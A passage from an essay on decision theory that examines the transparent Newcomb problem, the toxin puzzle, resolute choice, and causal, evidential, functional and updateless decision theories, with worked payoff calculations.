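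Schwarz objects that the answer varies with what "depends" means. If it means that the act is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means that the outcome would have been different had the agent acted differently, defenders of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair either, because the payoff also depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't affect. Schwarz can see a reading on which FDT does better in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is designed to favour FDT.

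The boundary between problems is also easy to move. Suppose an agent knows from the start that a coin will decide whether it faces Newcomb's problem or the Revenge. What it would do in each branch is now part of a single problem, which is fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition. With an infallible demon, one-boxing in the Newcomb branch is worth $500,500 on average, and two-boxing there is worth $501,000. The best policy is to two-box in both branches, which is what an agent that chooses by policy would do. So the Revenge hurts only one-boxers that hadn't allowed for it. This helps the case for one-boxing, but it also means agents should one-box only if they think such demons are rare enough.

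Another way to define fair tests is to treat a decision problem as a function from decision procedures to outcomes. A decision procedure takes an agent's beliefs and available acts, and returns an act. In the transparent problem, the predictor first consults the procedure, which then chooses again in front of the real boxes. Nobody may look at how the procedure works, so a madman can't single out followers of CDT who behave like everybody else.

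A procedure can then be judged only on problems in which the beliefs it receives match what happens when it makes the choices. This excludes some familiar examples, such as the Smoking Lesion, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking is harmless. If everyone follows CDT and enjoys smoking, everyone smokes, with or without the lesion. Smoking is then no evidence of having the lesion, so an agent that believes it is evidence is mistaken, and it would be unfair to hold the resulting choice against any theory.

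Whether the transparent problem passes depends on how strict the requirement is. Under observation calibration, an agent's probabilities given an observation must match what happens in the cases where the observation is true. The predictor may then consider what an agent would do in front of a full box that never appears, and one-boxing has the higher average payoff. A stricter requirement is that the agent's beliefs be accurate every time the procedure is consulted, even in the predictor's imagination. An agent that seems to see a full box would then have to allow that the predictor might only be imagining it, which changes the problem.

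Observation calibration is less obviously tailored to FDT than Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, but it doesn't produce a single winner. Newcomb's problem and the Revenge both count as decision problems on this approach, because the demon in the Revenge only needs to find out what the procedure returns in another situation. No procedure does best in both problems if it doesn't know how likely each one is.

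### Testing theories instead of acts

Greene calls a theory "success-first" if its purpose is to make its followers successful rather than to defend a particular formula for expected utility. He thinks disputes about success are best treated as disputes about experiments. As in a drug trial, the experimenter varies one factor, holds everything independent of it fixed, and compares the results. The experiments can be imaginary, because the description of a decision problem is enough to work out the result.

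If the factor is the act, and we hold fixed whatever the act doesn't cause, two-boxers get $1,000 more whether or not the boxes are transparent. If we hold fixed only what the act gives no evidence about, one-boxing wins when B is opaque and loses when the agent can see into it. If the factor is the decision theory the agent follows, a theory that recommends one-boxing wins in both cases. According to Greene, this explains why intelligent people can favour one-boxing in the transparent problem, even though Arntzenius calls them "insane". They can accept all of CDT's claims about causes and still ask what following a theory causes.

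Greene sets three conditions for a proper test. First, the agent's probabilities must match the real chances. A theory is not at fault for an agent's mistaken probabilities, just as a flu treatment is no worse for failing to cure people who only think they have flu. Second, the agent must have unlimited power to calculate. Third, rewards must not depend essentially on which theory the agent follows, which again excludes the madman. Newcomb's Revenge appears to meet all three conditions, since its demon rewards a predicted act, though the act belongs to another problem. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every proper test.

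The existing success-first theories also fail his own test, which requires such a theory to recommend one-boxing in the opaque problem and smoking in the Smoking Lesion.

David Gauthier's theory recommends carrying out a plan that was worth adopting at some earlier time, but doesn't specify when. Edward McClennen's requires the agent to have actually made a resolution, so it fails when nobody has warned the agent about the prediction. Meacham's cohesive decision theory needs only a hypothetical commitment, made from the agent's initial probabilities. Greene thinks the theory has to evaluate this commitment causally to get the smoking case right. But then its verdict on Newcomb's problem depends on how likely it is, before any evidence, that the agent is living at a time before the prediction. With a nearly perfect predictor, the theory recommends two-boxing if that probability is below about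 0.001. Greene doubts that the probability has a definite value.

Greene says that an experiment can't test an agent's theory if the prediction comes before the agent's birth, since following a theory then has no effect on the prediction. It might instead test whatever produces such agents. This restriction is principled, but it leaves out the cases in which CDT is most consistent, including the one Meacham uses against it.

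The argument for judging decision theories by how well their followers do is that it would be odd for rationality to be a handicap. Greene suggests that once we remove bad luck, false beliefs and poor abilities, which can all keep agents from getting what they want, the agents that do best should be the rational ones. Defenders of CDT already deny this attractive idea when they say that the predictor happens to reward an irrational act.

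### A theorem and a simulation

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) formalizes the idea of testing decision theories. He imagines a policy-maker who can get a whole population to follow one theory, for example through education. The performance of a theory d is E(U(d)), the average utility people would get if everyone followed d.

Sjölander also proposes a new theory, personal decision theory (PDT). As he defines CDT, an agent chooses the act that would have the best results on average if everyone in the population performed it. An agent following PDT chooses the act that would be best for that particular agent:

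choose the act a that maximizes E(U(a, ε) | ε; m)

Here ε stands for everything that distinguishes this agent from others, U(a, ε) is the utility it would get from a, and m is its model of the world. Sjölander proves that no theory performs better than PDT if two assumptions hold:

- Correct models: followers of each theory are right about the quantities that their theory uses. For PDT, this means that each agent knows exactly how much utility each act would bring it.
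- No direct effect: following a theory affects an agent's utility only through the act it leads to, so U(a, d) = U(a) for every act a and theory d.

No other theory would give a follower of PDT more utility, because they already get the highest utility that any of their available acts would bring, and another theory could only lead them to one of the same acts. Suppose smoking would be good for 60% of people and bad for the rest, with a utility of 1 for the better choice and 0 for the worse. If everyone followed CDT, everyone would smoke and the average utility would be 0.6, compared with 1 if everyone followed PDT.

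Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption, as Sjölander points out. The predictor may respond to the theory an agent follows, and the theory then affects the agent's wealth through the prediction as well as through the act. PDT recommends two-boxing, but the theorem no longer guarantees that this performs best. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing prediction would rise if the population followed CDT instead of EDT. Sjölander assumes that theories leading to the same act are equally likely to produce a given prediction. In the opaque problem, CDT then performs better than EDT only if

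Δ < (amount in box A) / (possible amount in box B)

With the usual amounts, the ratio is 0.001. If the predictor tracks the theory with 99% accuracy, Δ is 0.98 and EDT is far ahead. If changing the theory has no effect on the prediction, Δ is 0 and CDT is ahead by $1,000. If we replace EDT with a theory that one-boxes only on seeing B full, the same calculation for the transparent problem gives a threshold of 0.00099. So the theorem doesn't vindicate two-boxing, and the formula favours one-boxing only where a change of theory would change the prediction.

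*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) compares FDT with CDT in a computer simulation of the transparent problem. The simulation started with 3,000 agents, half following each theory, and ran for 100 generations. In each generation, every agent faced the boxes 100 times. The predictor was right 99% of the time, box A held $1,000, and box B could hold $10,000. The program then copied 1% of the agents, removed 1%, and gave 0.1% a random theory. Richer agents were more likely to be copied, and poorer agents were more likely to be removed.

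Followers of FDT soon took over, even when every agent began as a follower of CDT. This is unsurprising, because an agent following FDT could expect 0.99 × $10,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $9,910 a round, and one following CDT only $1,100. Topper then ran six simulations with random amounts of up to a million in each box and a random accuracy between 50% and 100%. FDT quickly took over in three of them. If the amounts are drawn independently and the larger goes in B, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff in about 61% of cases, so three out of six is close to the expected number. In the other cases, followers of FDT also two-box and do no better than followers of CDT.

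In another of Topper's simulations, agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma after receiving a signal about each other's type. FDT did well only if the signal was reliable enough. When CDT agents began with a majority of about nine to one and no agent changed its theory at random, the proportions stayed about the same.

Topper's program, which he hoped would settle the dispute about the thousand dollars empirically, only applies the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy that he gave it, and two-boxers already agree about both. Schwarz accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. He adds that evolution could produce the same cooperative behaviour in followers of CDT by making them vengeful or making them care about others. Such agents would still take both transparent boxes, but he thinks real agents almost never face that choice.

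### From a rich population to a single choice

Suppose 1,000 agents that would one-box only on seeing B full and 1,000 that would always two-box each face the transparent problem once. With a 99% accurate predictor, they can expect these results:

| | Would one-box on seeing B full | Would always two-box |
|---|---|---|
| See B full | 990 agents get $1,000,000 each | 10 agents get $1,001,000 each |
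| See B empty | 10 agents get $1,000 each | 990 agents get $1,000 each |
| Average | $990,010 | $11,000 |

Among agents that see a full box, two-boxers are $1,000 richer than one-boxers, and among those that see an empty box, the two are equally rich. Yet one-boxers are much richer overall, because far more of them see a full box. Statisticians call a similar reversal Simpson's paradox. The usual advice is to compare the totals if the thing under study affects which group someone is in, and to compare within the groups if it doesn't. An agent's disposition affects whether it sees a full box, but its act in front of the box doesn't.

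The totals therefore support becoming a one-boxer before the prediction, which even CDT recommends. They also show that one-boxers aren't just bad at getting money. But to conclude that an agent looking at the million should leave the thousand, we still need the premise that an act is rational if the best way of deciding recommends it. Schwarz rejects this premise because he thinks how an agent got into a situation generally has no bearing on what it should do there. He would rather compare theories by how well their followers do once they are in a given situation, and CDT does better than FDT on that measure. He admits he can't prove that his measure is the right one. Records of who got rich can't prove it either, since both sides accept them. One-boxers need a reason to leave the thousand that still applies after an agent has seen the million.

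## Can an earlier plan give a reason to leave the thousand dollars?

An earlier plan might give the agent a reason to leave the thousand dollars. Suppose the agent hears about the predictor well in advance and decides to take only box B if it sees the million there. When it later sees the million, it has to choose between following the plan and taking both boxes.

The problem has four stages: the agent makes a plan, the predictor fills box B or leaves it empty, the agent looks at the boxes, and the agent takes one box or two. Decision theorists distinguish three kinds of chooser. A naive chooser picks whichever plan looks best, without asking whether it will stick to it, and chooses afresh at every later stage. It plans to leave the thousand and then takes it. A sophisticated chooser works backwards from the last stage. It knows that it would take both boxes if it saw B full, so it rules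 out any plan to leave the thousand in that case. A resolute chooser picks the best plan and carries it out, even if another act looks better when the time comes.

The predictor responds to what the agent would really do, so the expected payoff is $11,000 for both the naive and the sophisticated chooser, and $990,010 for the resolute chooser. Now suppose someone sells a $5,000 device that forces its owner to leave the thousand on seeing B full. The naive chooser trusts itself to leave the thousand anyway, so it doesn't buy the device and its expected payoff stays at $11,000. The sophisticated chooser buys the device and raises its expected payoff to $985,010, which is $5,000 less than that of the resolute chooser, who doesn't need the device.

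### Binding oneself

The device binds the agent. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem, many of the one-boxers among his students had something like this in mind. They argued that committing to one-boxing makes the million likely to be there, and after some discussion they agreed that this also holds when the boxes are transparent.

Meacham points out that "binding" could mean that the agent has extra options now, so that for every strategy it might follow, there is an act that takes it straight to the outcome the strategy would have produced. Or, he notes, it could mean that the agent has extra willpower, so that it does whatever it plans.

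When Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne claim that agents do better if they can bind themselves, they must mean binding that gives agents extra options. Willpower alone would not help an agent that follows CDT or EDT. If the agent plans to do what its theory recommends at each stage, it ends up where it would have ended up anyway. If it plans to leave the thousand and does so, it is no longer following its theory. So adding willpower to a standard theory can't produce resolute choice, which requires a different view of what to do in front of the full box.

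Meacham argues that CDT and EDT can't be excused on the grounds that their followers are unable to bind themselves, and compares this excuse with one that some defenders of CDT give in a problem called Death in Damascus. A man must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death has used a very reliable prediction of his choice to decide which city to wait in. As soon as the man decides on one city, CDT favours the other. The defenders reply that the trouble goes away if he can let a coin decide. But if Death can't foresee how the coin will land, the man's chance of surviving rises from almost none to even. That makes it a different problem, and good advice there doesn't make up for bad advice in the original one. Meacham adds that it would also be desirable to be omniscient, yet we don't ignore a theory's odd results for agents who aren't.

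A better principle is that it's unfair to blame a particular theory for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding. This doesn't help CDT or EDT, because the resolute chooser gets the million without binding. Schwarz is less persuaded by the comparison, because he thinks ideally rational agents do need to be able to randomize, and he has some sympathy for the same view about binding.

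Schwarz has a different objection to using binding as an argument for one-boxing. An agent that has bound itself is an automaton by the time it reaches the boxes, so it can't be an example of someone who rationally decides to leave the thousand. This seems right about bound agents, but a resolute chooser can see the money, know that it is free to take it all, and still leave the thousand. Unless it is acting blindly, it must think that the plan gives it a reason to do so.

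### A plan to drink a toxin

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle is the usual test of whether plans give reasons of this kind. In the version told in Spohn's *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), a scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you have formed the intention to drink a glass of toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check whether you have the intention, and the payment doesn't depend on whether you drink. By noon the scan will be over, and drinking will only make you sick. You know this tonight, so it is hard to see how you could intend to drink.

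If the scientist tells you at breakfast that you have won, the puzzle is very close to the transparent Newcomb problem. The $10,000 corresponds to the million, and drinking corresponds to leaving the thousand. The main difference is that the scanner detects an intention, while the predictor predicts an act. Someone who sincerely intends to drink and unexpectedly changes their mind at noon keeps the prize, but someone who changes their mind in front of the glass boxes gets both the million and the thousand only if the predictor failed to expect it.

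Edward McClennen, who developed the theory of resolute choice, would say that you should drink the toxin. He argues that resolute choosers do better than sophisticated ones by the standards of the later self as well as the earlier one. At noon you are $10,000 richer than a sophisticated chooser, and you will surely agree that this is worth some sickness. But you could agree and still pour the toxin down the sink, because your choice at noon is only between drinking and not drinking, and you have the $10,000 either way.

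Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, defends a more selective rule. An agent should carry on with a plan as long as it expects to do better by carrying on than it would have expected to do if it had never adopted the plan. In the toxin puzzle, carrying on leaves the agent with $10,000 and a bad afternoon, and without the plan it would have had nothing, so it should drink the toxin. In front of the full box, carrying on leaves the agent with $1,000,000, and without the plan it would have expected $11,000, so it should leave the thousand.

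The comparison leaves out the option that makes the problem hard, which is to have adopted the plan and drop it now for $1,001,000. Gauthier leaves it out because agents who would take that option don't get the chance. MacIntosh (2022), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, attributes to Gauthier the view that the correct theory of rationality is the one that would best serve rationality's aim if we obeyed it. The argument repeats the disputed step from good ways of deciding to good acts, with plans in place of theories. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, denies that drinking the toxin becomes rational just because intending to drink it was rational. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticizes both Gauthier's and McClennen's solutions.

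Even someone who accepts Gauthier's rule may not like its result if the prediction is about what the agent would do on seeing B empty. The best policy is then the contrary one, which leaves the thousand only when B is empty and has an expected payoff of $990,990. One time in a hundred, an agent with this policy finds B empty and has to walk away with nothing. It could have expected $11,000 without the plan, so by Gauthier's rule it should drop the plan and take the thousand. The predictor foresees this, so the agent's expected payoff is only $11,000. McClennen's chooser would keep to the plan even on finding B empty, so its expected payoff would be $990,990.

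### Stable intentions

The philosopher Michael Bratman observes in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (2009) that people settle on partial plans in advance, fill them in as they go, and rely on them to organize their own activities and coordinate with others. Plans would be useless for this if people reconsidered them whenever something else looked attractive, so intentions need some stability.

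It doesn't follow that you should drink the toxin. According to Alberts's *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman finds resolute choice too rigid, because it can stop people from responding when they come to evaluate their options differently. He also thinks sophisticated choice can't explain why people should sometimes stay with an intention they now rank below another option. Under his own no-regret condition, roughly, you should stick to your plan if you would later be glad you did and would regret having given it up. Someone who plans to drink one glass of wine with dinner, and wants a second after the first, will be glad the next morning to have stopped at one. Someone who drinks the toxin has no reason to be glad they did, because the money was already safe before noon.

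Bratman's condition gives the same answer for the boxes. An agent that takes both has $1,001,000 and will not later wish it had a thousand dollars less. His account explains why plans matter, but it favours two-boxing.

Richard Holton's account of resolutions looks more promising for one-boxers. A resolution is an intention meant to withstand desires the agent expects to have, and it can be rational not to reconsider it even if reconsidering would lead the agent to give it up. Hinchman (2017), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, asks why the agent's perspective at the time of action shouldn't decide whether to keep the intention. He answers that people who form an intention expect their later selves to be swept along by a story about themselves in which they follow through.

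A habit of not reconsidering may well lead an agent to leave the thousand dollars. But the case for such habits is strongest where second thoughts tend to be worse than first ones, as they are after a glass of wine. Seeing a full box doesn't impair the agent's judgement, and the agent knew all along that $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. If it does reconsider, the habit gives it no reason to turn down the extra money.

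### Does Spohn's argument survive a transparent box?

Spohn argues that CDT itself recommends drinking the toxin in the toxin puzzle and taking one box in Newcomb's problem. He had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976, but he came to find the complaint that predictors reward irrationality self-pitying.

He puts the agent's decision into its causal model as an event separate from the act that follows, and calls such a model reflexive. In the toxin puzzle, the decision you make tonight affects both the scanner's reading and whether you drink at noon. Deciding to drink brings $10,000 and some sickness, while deciding not to drink brings nothing, so by ordinary causal reasoning you should decide to drink.

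If we remove the decision from the model, the reading and the drinking are still correlated, because the decision caused both. Spohn represents this correlation by an arrow from the drinking to the reading, though he doesn't mean that drinking affects the past. The arrow stands in for the missing decision, and an agent that uses this model to calculate what to do will drink.

Spohn insists that this is not a form of EDT. In the Smoking Lesion, he agrees with other causal decision theorists that someone who wants to smoke should smoke. But suppose the desire to smoke causes cancer directly, by some route other than smoking. A rational person who knew this wouldn't have the desire and wouldn't smoke. Evidence matters to Spohn only in cases like this, where the agent's own decision or desire is the common cause.

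In Newcomb's problem, Spohn takes the decision to cause both the prediction and the act. Ellery Eells had drawn a similar diagram, but with the common cause before the decision. On Eells's version, once the agent knows its own state of mind, the act gives it no further evidence about the prediction, so it should take both boxes, whereas on Spohn's version it should take only one.

The obvious objection is that people in Newcomb's problem start deliberating after the prediction. Spohn replies that they may have been committed to one-boxing all along and only discover this by deliberating. In the same way, you have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa, though you may never have thought about it. Spohn admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

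To apply the theory to transparent boxes, we need to add the agent's observation. Spohn allows an agent to decide on any strategy it can carry out. If you have lost your glasses, you can't adopt the strategy of looking in the fridge if they are there, because you don't know where they are. But an agent can adopt the strategy of taking only B if B is full and both boxes otherwise, because it will see what is in B. If it decides on this before the prediction, the decision causes the predictor to fill B with probability 0.99, just as deciding to take one box does when B is opaque, and CDT values the strategy at $990,010.

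Spohn's model describes an agent at the first decision that is still open. If the agent is still deciding when it sees the million, that decision comes after the prediction and can't cause it, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. Restoring Spohn's arrow doesn't help, because B is now certain to be full whichever act the agent supposes.

The argument therefore depends on the agent not reopening its early decision. For Spohn, being decided excludes even the thought that one might reconsider. Reconsidering would do no harm if the box were opaque, because an agent that takes itself to have been committed all along can go through Spohn's argument again and still conclude that it should take one box. If the box is transparent, an agent that reconsiders would conclude that it should take both. Seeing the million is strong evidence that the agent has been a one-boxer all along, but this only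 helps it predict what it is likely to do. Spohn's argument still supports having decided early when the box is transparent, but it gives an agent that is still making up its mind no reason to leave the thousand.

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, make a related argument about the opaque problem by comparing a decision to a golf swing. A golfer with a sore shoulder might reason that she should stop swinging as soon as she has hit the ball, since the rest of the swing can't affect it. She would then keep hitting bad shots, because the human body can't do the first half of a good swing without the second. In the same way, they argue, being examined by the predictor and choosing a box are parts of one process, which the agent's rationality holds together. But if a golfer found, as she watched a good shot fly towards the green, that she could stop after all and spare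 her shoulder, the analogy would give her no reason to keep swinging.

### When did the agent make the plan?

The case for keeping a plan is strongest when the agent adopted it before the prediction. Both CDT and EDT recommended adopting the plan, and doing so helped to put the million in the box. The agent can say that leaving the thousand is its side of an arrangement that has already brought it the million. Gauthier's comparison fits this situation. The reason for leaving the thousand is as good as the reason for drinking the toxin, so people who wouldn't drink the toxin will also want to take both boxes.

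If the agent makes the plan after the prediction but before looking, there is much less reason to keep it. By then only EDT recommends adopting it, because doing so is evidence that B is full. Once the agent has seen that B is full, that evidence is no longer needed, and the plan did not cause the million to be there. The agent would have been $1,000 richer without the plan, so Gauthier's comparison, if we read it causally, no longer supports carrying it out. The only reason left for keeping the plan is that it looked best at the time. Someone who formed the intention to drink the toxin an hour after the midnight scan would be in a similar position, and it is hard to see why they should drink it.

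Often the agent has no earlier plan, because it first hears about the predictor when it is already looking at the million. It then can't appeal to loyalty or to a bargain with an earlier self. McClennen's theory requires an actual resolution, so it doesn't apply in these cases.

Some philosophers think that a plan can give someone a reason to act even if they never adopted it. White (2017) discusses the self-torturer, someone who accepts money for one imperceptible increase in pain after another and ends up in agony. According to White, the self-torturer should be guided by the plan it would have been reasonable for him to adopt, whether or not he adopted it. Meacham's cohesive decision theory also doesn't require the agent to have adopted the plan.

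A hypothetical plan may be one that the agent wouldn't carry out. On Meacham's theory, the alcoholic should go to the bar, because the best plan is to go and not drink, even though she doesn't expect to keep to it. Considering only plans that the agent would carry out avoids this problem, but then an agent that expects to take both boxes could never appeal to a plan of taking one. A hypothetical plan also depends on who is supposed to be making it and what they know. Someone who knew that B was full would plan to take both.

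### What should make an agent drop its plan

Bratman's complaint that resolute choice is too rigid applies if the agent must keep to its plan whatever happens, but nobody needs to defend so strict a requirement. If you learn at noon that someone has swapped the toxin for a deadly poison, you should not drink it. Similarly, if the agent sees a million in box B and then learns that the predictor was ill and an assistant filled the boxes for everyone, it should take both.

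Seeing the million is also new information that makes another act look better, but the plan already provided for it. We can test any new fact by asking whether adding an instruction for it to the original plan would have made the plan better or worse. Adding "take both if an assistant filled every box" costs nothing, because it doesn't change what the predictor expects the agent to do when the predictor has filled the box itself. Adding "take both if B is full" costs $979,010. So the agent should abandon the plan on learning about the assistant, but not on seeing the million.

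Critics will call this rule-worship, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's name for obeying a rule when breaking it would better serve the rule's own purpose. The agent adopted its plan to get more money, and following the plan now means giving up a thousand dollars. A one-boxer can reply that no better rule was available. Ordinary rules fail in odd cases because nobody can list every exception in advance, but here a rule that let the agent take both boxes after seeing the million would probably have kept the million out of the box. This reply defends the rule well, but it doesn't answer Smart's question, which was why anyone should obey even the best rule when disobeying it does more good.

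Bratman tries to block the charge by restricting how far the benefits of having plans can justify particular acts. He thinks this suits people better than McClennen's view, which has no such restriction, but conjectures that McClennen's view may be more appropriate for designing an artificial planner with limited resources. The test for new facts doesn't settle this dispute, but it works just as well on a plan that nobody made, so a plan's authority needn't come from the agent's having made it.

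### Should an agent's choices work together?

One possible reason for an agent to care about a plan that covers situations other than its current one is that its choices belong to a single agent and should not work against each other. Schwarz denies this in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a response to Arif Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance case. Box A is empty, and an opaque box B contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only B. After choosing, but before B is opened, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

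| Plan | If the predictor expected one-boxing | If the predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| one-box, bet that the prediction was right | $125 | −$75 |
| one-box, bet that the prediction was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| two-box, bet that the prediction was right | $25 | $25 |
| two-box, bet that the prediction was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

At the betting stage, the agent should clearly bet that the prediction was right, because the predictor is very reliable. Yet both plans that include this bet are worse than some other plan in each column. On the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, the agent takes one box, bets that the prediction was right, and expects $125, knowing that the opposite choice at both stages would have paid $175. The agent learns nothing relevant between the two choices, so new information can't explain the mismatch.

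Ahmed thinks this undermines the reasoning behind two-boxing. Schwarz replies that an agent controls only what it does now and should treat its future acts like those of another agent. Two players who both defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone. If an agent can't choose a whole plan, its present act can't be criticized for not fitting the best one. By contrast, *A plan-based causal decision theory* (Rothfus 2022) proposes a form of CDT that values present and future acts in the same way. But an agent looking at the full box has only one act left, so this theory presumably wouldn't stop it from taking both boxes.

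Treating oneself as a series of strangers seems odd. One might argue that something is an agent because its parts and choices serve a common purpose, as a shark's skin helps it swim. Good advice to an agent shouldn't set its choices against each other. An agent's willingness to take both boxes when B is full is why it finds B empty in nearly every other case.

This argument depends on what the common purpose is. Suppose an agent's choices conflict if changing them would make things better from the standpoint of one choice and no worse from the standpoint of any other. Then always taking both boxes involves no conflict. An agent that sees a full box, and takes that as given, would lose $1,000 by leaving the thousand. An agent that sees an empty box, and takes that as given, would gain nothing from choosing differently on seeing a full one.

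There is a conflict only if the agent at the full box cares about how it does in the cases where B is empty. Then the two choices share the aim of getting as much money as possible on average across all the cases, and taking both boxes when B is full defeats that aim. But an agent could care only about the money it gets in the actual world. Its choices would still share an aim, and it would take both boxes. So the argument from shared purpose gives a reason to leave the thousand dollars only to agents that already care about worlds they have ruled out, and it doesn't establish that an agent must care about them.

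### Caring about the plan, or about one's past self

An easier way to leave the thousand is to want something besides money. *Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009) suggests this for the toxin puzzle. Kavka's rules don't let you bet with someone else that you will drink the toxin, but you might make what the psychologist George Ainslie calls a private side bet, by promising yourself to drink it. If you would lose enough self-respect by breaking the promise, you have a new reason to drink. Levy objects that intending to do something isn't the same as promising oneself to do it. That seems right, but it doesn't show that people can't also make such promises.

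In the box problem, the promise needn't be very strong. If the agent values keeping it at more than $1,000, taking only B is the better act even by CDT and EDT, and the agent can expect to gain $979,010 by making the promise before the prediction. Anyone who expects to meet a predictor therefore has a good practical reason to make such a promise, but the promise changes the problem, just as gratitude did in the desert case.

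On a more ambitious version, taking both boxes is the rational act, but how an agent should commit its future selves is a separate question. The agent can resolve, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed itself to, including in situations it has never considered. When it sees that the box is full, it leaves the thousand dollars to cooperate with its past self, though it may think the act irrational. People can do this in small ways. For example, telling yourself at night to get up early can be enough to get you out of bed. The resolution can't affect earlier predictions, but this rarely matters, because hardly anyone has faced a predictor that studied them closely before they made such a resolution.

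This makes it easier to understand how someone could leave the thousand, and a follower of CDT can agree that the resolution is worth making. But it may have little value. In a dialogue in a comment on *Can you control the past?*, Alice suggests committing to one-boxing right away, just in case, and Bob replies that they are very unlikely ever to need the commitment.

The resolution also gives an agent who hasn't made it no reason to leave the $1,000. Someone who first thinks of it in front of a full box would lose $1,000 by applying it to the present choice. They could take both boxes now and start being loyal to their past selves tomorrow.

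## What if the agent chooses a whole policy before taking account of what it sees?

An agent doesn't need to have planned ahead if, when it chooses, it can work out which policy was best by its prior and do what that policy assigns to what it sees. Such an agent is updateless. It usually behaves just like an agent that conditions on its observations. The transparent boxes are an exception, because the agent's policy affects what it is likely to see.

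### Why the order usually doesn't matter

Suppose there is no predictor, and someone fills box B if a fair coin lands heads. The agent sees what is in B before it chooses. The expected payoff of a policy is then

0.5 × (payoff of its act on seeing B full) + 0.5 × (payoff of its act on seeing B empty)

The act on seeing B full appears only in the first half of this sum, so the agent can choose it without thinking about the other half. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more there, which adds $500 to the total. The same goes for the act on seeing B empty. The best policy to choose in advance is therefore to take both boxes whatever the agent sees, for an average of $501,000. An agent that looks first and then conditions on what it sees will also take both.

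The reasoning works for any number of observations. Write π(o) for the act that policy π assigns to observation o, and u(o, a) for the expected utility of act a given o. If the probability of each observation is the same under every policy, the value of a policy is

V(π) = sum over o of P(o) × u(o, π(o))

Each act appears in only one term. If the agent can combine any act on one observation with any act on another, it gets the highest total by picking, for each o, the act with the highest u(o, a). Conditioning on o recommends the same act. For a given o, P(o) scales every act's value equally, so it can't change their order unless it is zero.

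Economists call this agreement dynamic consistency. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, call a criterion dynamically consistent if the rule it ranks highest in advance still prescribes a best action once the data are in. A regulator that publishes a rule for approving drugs and then rejects a drug that satisfies the rule is inconsistent in this sense. They say it is well known that someone with a single prior who updates it by Bayes' rule has no reason to deviate like this. The relevant assumption in their model is that the probability of the data depends on the state of the world but not on the rule for responding to the data.

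Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory on LessWrong, made the same point with an urn in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009). The urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, an agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The policy with the highest average score over all possible orders of the balls is to state the proportion of red balls left: 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, 3/8 after two. Dai's agent follows this policy without ever updating its prior, so it makes the same predictions as an agent that does update.

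### The step that fails

With a predictor, the probabilities in the sum are no longer the same for every policy. Under the fill rule, the value of a policy is

V(π) = P(full; π) × u(full, π(full)) + P(empty; π) × u(empty, π(empty))

where P(full; π) is 0.99 if π one-boxes on seeing B full and 0.01 if it doesn't. The act on seeing B full now affects both terms, so the agent can't choose it by looking at one term alone.

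If an agent two-boxes on seeing B empty, switching from one-boxing to two-boxing on seeing B full loses it $979,010 on average. It gains $1,000 in the 1% of cases where B is still full, which is worth $10. But in another 98% of cases it now finds B empty and gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000, which costs $979,020. An agent that conditions on seeing B full counts only the gain, and counts it as the full $1,000 because conditioning divides by the probability of seeing B full.

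This problem arises only for the choice the agent makes on seeing B full. What the agent would do on seeing B empty doesn't change either probability, so conditioning does no harm there and correctly recommends taking the thousand. If the prediction were instead about what the agent would do on seeing B empty, the problem would arise only for that choice.

Threats have the same structure. The LessWrong article *Updateless Decision Theory* describes Alice, who says she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Suppose Alice loses 10 from a theft and another 20 from taking revenge. If Bob steals with probability 0.9 from people who would let it go, and 0.05 from people who wouldn't, then Alice loses 9 on average if her policy is to let it go, and 1.5 if her policy is revenge. But once Bob has stolen from her, revenge only adds to her loss. Standard game theory excludes strategies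 that depend on carrying out such a threat. An updateless Alice would take revenge, provided that Bob responds to her policy. If he steals just as often either way, revenge raises her expected loss from 9 to 27.

How we interpret the supposition that an agent follows a policy also affects whether the probabilities depend on that policy. An agent that compares policies after the prediction, by what each would cause, still takes both boxes, as a follower of CDT does. So comparing policies using the prior probabilities isn't enough to make an agent leave the thousand. It must also treat its policy as bearing on a prediction already made.

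### The updateless rule

With that understood, the rule is short:

π* = the policy π with the highest value of: sum over histories h of P(h; π) × U(h)

act = π*(what the agent sees)

A history is a complete way for things to go, and P(h; π) is its prior probability supposing that the agent follows π. As an algorithm, the rule has four steps:

1. Set the observation aside and list every policy.
2. For each policy, list the possible histories, with their prior probabilities and payoffs.
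3. Add up probability times payoff, and keep the policy with the highest total.
4. Look up the observation in that policy and perform the act.

For the boxes, each of the four policies has two histories, one with B full and one with B empty. The totals are again $990,010, $990,000, $11,000 and $10,010, and the agent keeps the policy with the highest, which is to one-box if it sees B full and two-box if it sees B empty. It then looks up "B full" and takes only B. If the prediction is instead about what the agent does on seeing B empty, the histories change at step 2, and the agent keeps the policy of two-boxing if it sees B full and one-boxing if it sees B empty. The act therefore varies with the fill rule, as a solution requires.

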